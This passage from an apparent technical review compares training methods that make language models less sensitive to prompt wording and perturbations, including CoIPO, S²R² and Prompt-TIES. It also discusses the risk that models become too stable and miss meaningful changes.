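CoIPO was the most accurate in every column. On Qwen, it also had the smallest drop under noise, 0.5 points. On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning dropped slightly less than CoIPO (3.2 points against 3.9) but was nine points less accurate on noisy prompts, so anyone comparing only the drops would pick the less accurate model.

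The Llama baseline was unusually weak. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clean prompts from 62% to 41%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. CoIPO's lead over ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts was also smaller for larger models, falling from 6.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.9 for the 72B version. On the 14B version, CoIN scored lower than the untrained model.

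The benchmarks cover the same types of task as the training data, so these results don't contradict Sadrieh and Štefánik's finding that stability carries over poorly to new types of task. Yang and colleagues also checked whether CoIPO harmed other abilities. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.1% to 74.4%, but its success rate on a programming test fell from 35.6% to 32.8%. The two larger Qwen models improved on both. These tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether the models became more stable on mathematics or code.

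### Stability within longer answers

Averages over a whole reply can hide a serious local error. A summary of a medical study might stay almost the same under a perturbation except that "reduced mortality" becomes "increased mortality". Li and colleagues designed S²R², a form of LoRA training for summaries, to penalise this kind of change.

The method splits each summary into segments at punctuation marks and represents each segment by the average of its internal vectors. It then matches the segments from the clean and perturbed inputs at the lowest total cost, where similar segments cost less to match. The cost of matching segment u is its drift, dᵤ, and the loss for a summary with U segments is:

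L_sem = (1/U) Σ dᵤ + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β · dᵤ)

The second term is close to the largest drift when β is large. For example, when β is 10 and four segments drift by 0.1 and one by 0.8, the average drift is 0.24 and the second term is 0.80. If all five drift by 0.24, the average is the same but the second term is only 0.40. Training therefore penalizes a summary more when the drift is concentrated in one segment. A further penalty keeps the LoRA weights small, so that they amplify the disturbance less.

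Li and colleagues compared S²R² with R3F and SMART, two older methods that penalise differences between whole outputs. They tested three models on news and biomedical articles altered with typos and deletions, synonyms, or paraphrases. For BART-base on news articles, they report that the change in Rouge-L was 81% smaller with S²R² than with SMART. However, their average for S²R², 0.12%, appears to let gains and losses cancel. Averaging the sizes of the three changes, regardless of direction, gives 0.26% for S²R², which is about 60% smaller than the 0.65% for SMART, though both are tiny.

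Results elsewhere were mixed. For Mistral 7B on biomedical articles, Rouge-L changed less with S²R² than with SMART (7.5% against 12.4%), but the meaning of the summaries changed more, according to an automatic measure. For a T5 model on the same articles, meaning changed much less with S²R² than with SMART, but typos and deletions changed Rouge-L by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART.

Some evidence suggests that the stability carries over to a new domain. A BART model trained on news and tested on biomedical articles had an average change in Rouge-L of about 2% with S²R² and 5% with SMART. Both tasks were summarisation, so this is an easier test than Sadrieh's. The training also has the same weakness as CoIN's. It feeds the model the reference summary after both the clean and the perturbed article, so it never compares the two summaries the model would write itself.

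### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids that weakness because the model produces its own answers or actions, and training rewards good results. A developer can give an agent the same task in several wordings or formats and reward success in each. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with XML-style tags but only 40% with ordinary prose, training on tags alone would leave the weaker format untested.

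Aissi and colleagues compared game-playing models' vectors across four formats. According to Sadrieh, they also added a contrastive loss during reinforcement learning to make the models less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh proposes trying Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE during reinforcement learning too, since commercial models usually go through it after fine-tuning and it could strengthen or weaken any stability they have gained.

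### When the answer should change

A model can also become too stable. "Is 5 mg a safe dose for this patient?" and "Would 5 mg be safe for this patient?" should get the same answer, but "Is 50 mg a safe dose for this patient?" may need a different one. Training that rewards similar outputs for similar inputs could teach the model to overlook small but important changes, such as an extra zero or an added "not".

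Faulty training pairs make a model more likely to ignore real differences in meaning. Many of the switches between active and passive voice in Chataigner and colleagues' study were faulty. If a rewrite changes who did what to whom, a consistency penalty trains the model to treat the two versions as equivalent. Li and colleagues' perturbations include random word deletions, which can remove a "not" from an article while the reference summary stays the same.

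CoIN and CoIPO give some protection because they also train the model to distinguish different inputs. But CoIN's contrasting inputs are other questions from the dataset, and CoIPO's come from other tasks. Neither method is designed to include questions that differ by one crucial word, which would be a much better test of whether the model still detects small changes in meaning.

The robustness tests described above don't measure this risk, because they only use changes meant to preserve the answer. A suitable test would pair each question with a paraphrase and a slightly edited version that has the opposite answer, then count how often the model keeps its answer for the paraphrase and changes it for the edited version. A model that always answers "yes" would score 100% on the first count and 0% on the second.

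Training can also make a model consistently wrong. Cross-entropy discourages this when the training answers are correct, but Sadrieh cites methods that train without labelled answers, using the model's own predictions on one paraphrase as the target for another. If the model answers "Sydney" to most wordings of the question about Australia's capital, such training could lead it to give that answer to the rest.

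Sadrieh examined six questions on which the shuffled version of Llama 3.2 1B varied its answers most. Each question had two possible answers and was asked in seven templates. The Prompt-TIES version gave the same answer in every template on four of the questions, and the total number of correct answers rose from 20 to 29 out of 42. Some of this change was to be expected, because he chose the questions for the shuffled model's instability. The constant answer was correct on three of the four questions. The fourth asked for the most likely result of a couple getting engaged. The shuffled model correctly chose "They planned a wedding" in three templates, but the Prompt-TIES model chose "They took some time apart" in all seven, so comparing its answers across those templates would not reveal the error.
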